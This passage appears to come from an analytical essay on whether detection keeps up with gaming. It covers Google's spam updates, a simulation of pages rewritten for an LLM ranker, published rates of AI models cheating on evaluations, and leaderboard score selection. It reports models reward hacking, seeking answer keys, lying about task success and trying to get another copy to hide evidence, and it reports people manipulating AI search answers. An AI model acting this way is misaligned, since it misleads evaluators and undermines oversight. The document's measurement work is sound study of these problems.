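The intervals became shorter, which could mean that spam was returning faster, that Google was improving its detector more quickly, or that it had started to announce smaller changes. Roll-out times don't help settle this, because they measure how long Google took to apply each change, not how long the change worked. Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, contrasts September's two-week roll-out with March's, which took 19.5 hours.

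Google disclosed little else. It described the June update only as "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that Google published no list of targets or blog post for the August update.

*Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), from GSQi, a consultancy that works with affected sites, compares spam updates to software patches for spam that has slipped through. It describes four unnamed sites that dropped in search rankings in August, all of which had published pages in bulk. One site covered a subject where bad information can do serious harm. It combined automatically assembled pages with AI-written text and lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries. Another consisted of product listings copied from Amazon with affiliate links added.

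These cases show that the August update hit some sites that most people would call spam. They don't measure recall or false positives, because the consultant looked only at sites that had lost traffic. It would be much more informative to repeat Bevendorff and colleagues' searches just before and after each update, then weekly until the next one.

According to Google, a site that cleans up its pages can improve if the automated systems learn "over a period of months" that it follows the rules. An honest site that the detector flags by mistake may have to wait about as long, or longer if its owner can't work out what to change.

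Google also extended the written scope of its rules on May 15, 2026, when it clarified that its spam policies apply to AI-generated responses in search (Google, *Latest documentation updates*). The change covers AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results, and AI Mode, a more conversational form of search. It added no new prohibitions, according to PPC Land (2026).

People were manipulating these answers before the clarification. PPC Land dates public reports of one simple method to May 2025, a year earlier. A company published an article ranking itself the best in its field, and AI Overviews repeated the claim. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* describes a test in which a BBC journalist got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to state falsely that he had won a South Dakota hot dog championship.

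A company can introduce a rule long before it can detect violations automatically. According to PPC Land, Google was still developing automatic detection for its site reputation policy in 2025, the year after the policy was introduced. The date of a policy is therefore a poor measure of whether detection is keeping pace, and so is the date when an AI developer adds a new kind of cheating to a list of forbidden behaviours.

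### Rewriting pages for an AI ranker

It is hard to judge how well a detector works without knowing what would have happened if it weren't there. *CHASE* gives a rough idea of this for search engines that rank pages with a language model. It simulates site owners who rewrite their pages over 20 rounds to suit a ranker that never changes, with no detector and no penalty.

The simulation covers six areas (retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate), with 20 queries in each and 5 to 10 documents per query. In every round, a language model ranks the documents. A program then compares the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of paragraphs and use of bold type, and picks the five that best distinguish the two groups. Another language model rewrites about 29% of the lower-ranked documents to resemble the top 10% on those five features, and is told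 to keep the facts the same.

Suppose pages that rank well average 12 paragraphs and the tortoise guide has 5. The rewriter would split the guide into about 12 paragraphs, making it look more like those pages without changing its advice to tortoise keepers.

A language model from a third company scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality. A correlation of 1 would mean the documents most like the winners were always the best, and 0 would mean resemblance did not predict quality. In a control experiment in three of the areas, the rewriter aimed for randomly chosen features instead of the winners'.

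| Area | Correlation at the start | After 20 rounds | Change | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | Not tested |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | Not tested |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | Not tested |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | −0.036 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | +0.014 |

The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average, and it fell further than in the control in every area that had one. This suggests that copying the winners weakened the connection with quality more than rewriting alone did. The comparison is rough, because the control used three random seeds instead of five and, in Debate, started from a correlation of 0.009 instead of 0.104. The decline was also uneven, and in News the correlation was higher after 15 rounds than at the start.

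All the correlations were weak from the beginning, and rewriting hardly changed the quality of the pages. On a five-point scale, the largest drop was from 3.02 to 2.84, in Books, while Retail rose from 3.51 to 3.62. But the winning features became a less reliable guide to which pages were good. The researchers measured resemblance to the winners rather than the ranking, so the results don't directly show that the ranking got worse.

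An LLM judge assigned the quality scores, so they are subject to the weaknesses of such judges. Three people also rated 60 of the documents, and their ratings correlated moderately with the judge's (0.58).

To test whether detection keeps pace in this setting, someone could repeat the simulation with a detector that demotes pages rewritten for the ranker, let the rewriter respond to the detector, and measure how much of the decline remains.

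### How often models cheat on tests

Rogero's review collects some of the many cheating rates that evaluators have published for AI models. In a report on February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a coding test. Anthropic examined the same model on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and documented 18 attempts to recover the answer key, of which 2 succeeded. Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, examined records of real coding sessions instead of tests and judged that nearly 2% contained flagrant or highly consequential cheating, such as lying about whether a task had succeeded.

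METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR (2026) presents its figure as a minimum because it counts only the cheating that METR found.

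These percentages are not comparable because they are shares of different things. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. It tries to cheat in 20 attempts and passes by cheating in 5 of them, and it solves the task honestly in another 5. Its cheating rate is 20% counting every attempt to cheat, 5% counting only the attempts that passed by cheating, and 50% as a share of successes. Cursor's figure of 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro is a share of successes, while the 80% for Opus 4.6 is a share of attempts. Tracking cheating over time requires using the same measure throughout.

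The model's instructions also need to stay the same. Rogero reproduces METR's 2025 results for several versions of a prompt. With the original wording, the model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and "Please do not reward hack" reduced the rate to 70%. When asked to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the model cheated 95% of the time. Some of this variation may be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

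The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Rogero reports that they generally did in Cursor's analysis, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Rogero also reports this pattern on ImpossibleBench, a test built to reveal cheating, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, more capable models cheated less. Kunvar Thaman's benchmark may explain part of the disagreement. Some models that did not cheat on its standard tasks cheated on harder versions, so a model can look more honest than it is once a test becomes easy for it. An audit should therefore include tasks that the current model often fails.

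These rates count only the cheating that evaluators detected, so a lower rate for the next model could mean that it cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR (2026) raised this problem in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It worried about this partly because the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

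METR added that ordinary pre-release tests can't settle the question, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In the audit above, an outside evaluator can draw the second sample but may know little about how training changed the model between the two samples.

### Scoring a test on which the model cheated

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide what score to report. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR usually counts an attempt that involved cheating as a failure, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

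| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for something the test was not meant to measure. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

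METR did not rely on any of these three numbers, and the highest was far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. It judged the model's abilities from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This conclusion is probably a better estimate than any of the three numbers, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

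Other evaluators can make the same comparison. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly as far as anyone can tell, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. A customer who needs at least 30% can use the result because all three scores are high enough, but one who needs 55% can't, because whether the model qualifies depends on how the evaluator treats the cheating.

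The lowest score also depends on the detector's recall. If the detector catches 80% of cheating, the 20 detected cases imply about 25 in total, and 5 of the 40 apparently honest successes are probably not honest. The lowest score is then 35% instead of 40%. With a recall of 50%, it would be 20%. An evaluator who corrects a score for cheating should also report an estimate of how much cheating the detector misses.

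### Picking the best of many scores

Developers can game a leaderboard even when none of their models cheats. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

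Choosing the highest of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating, and chance moves each measured rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will average about 20 points above the true rating. A company that tests only one version gets no such advantage. In practice the versions differ, so some of the gain is real, at least in the sense that voters prefer the chosen version's answers.

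Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. A developer can use this data to train a model for the kinds of questions voters ask, which may raise the model's rating more than its usefulness elsewhere.

The researchers recommended limiting private versions and publishing every score. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that they had announced their policy on testing unreleased models in 2024. They argued that a company that submitted fewer models was not being treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. They were more open to a proposal to change how the site chose which models to show voters.

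New votes after a model's release should gradually remove the part of its rating that came from luck, if the released model is the one the company tested, but they can't remove an advantage gained by tailoring answers to the voters. Checking the answers wouldn't reveal that a company chose its best-scoring version from several, since every answer may be honest. The leaderboard operator can find this in its records by counting how many versions each company tested for each published score.
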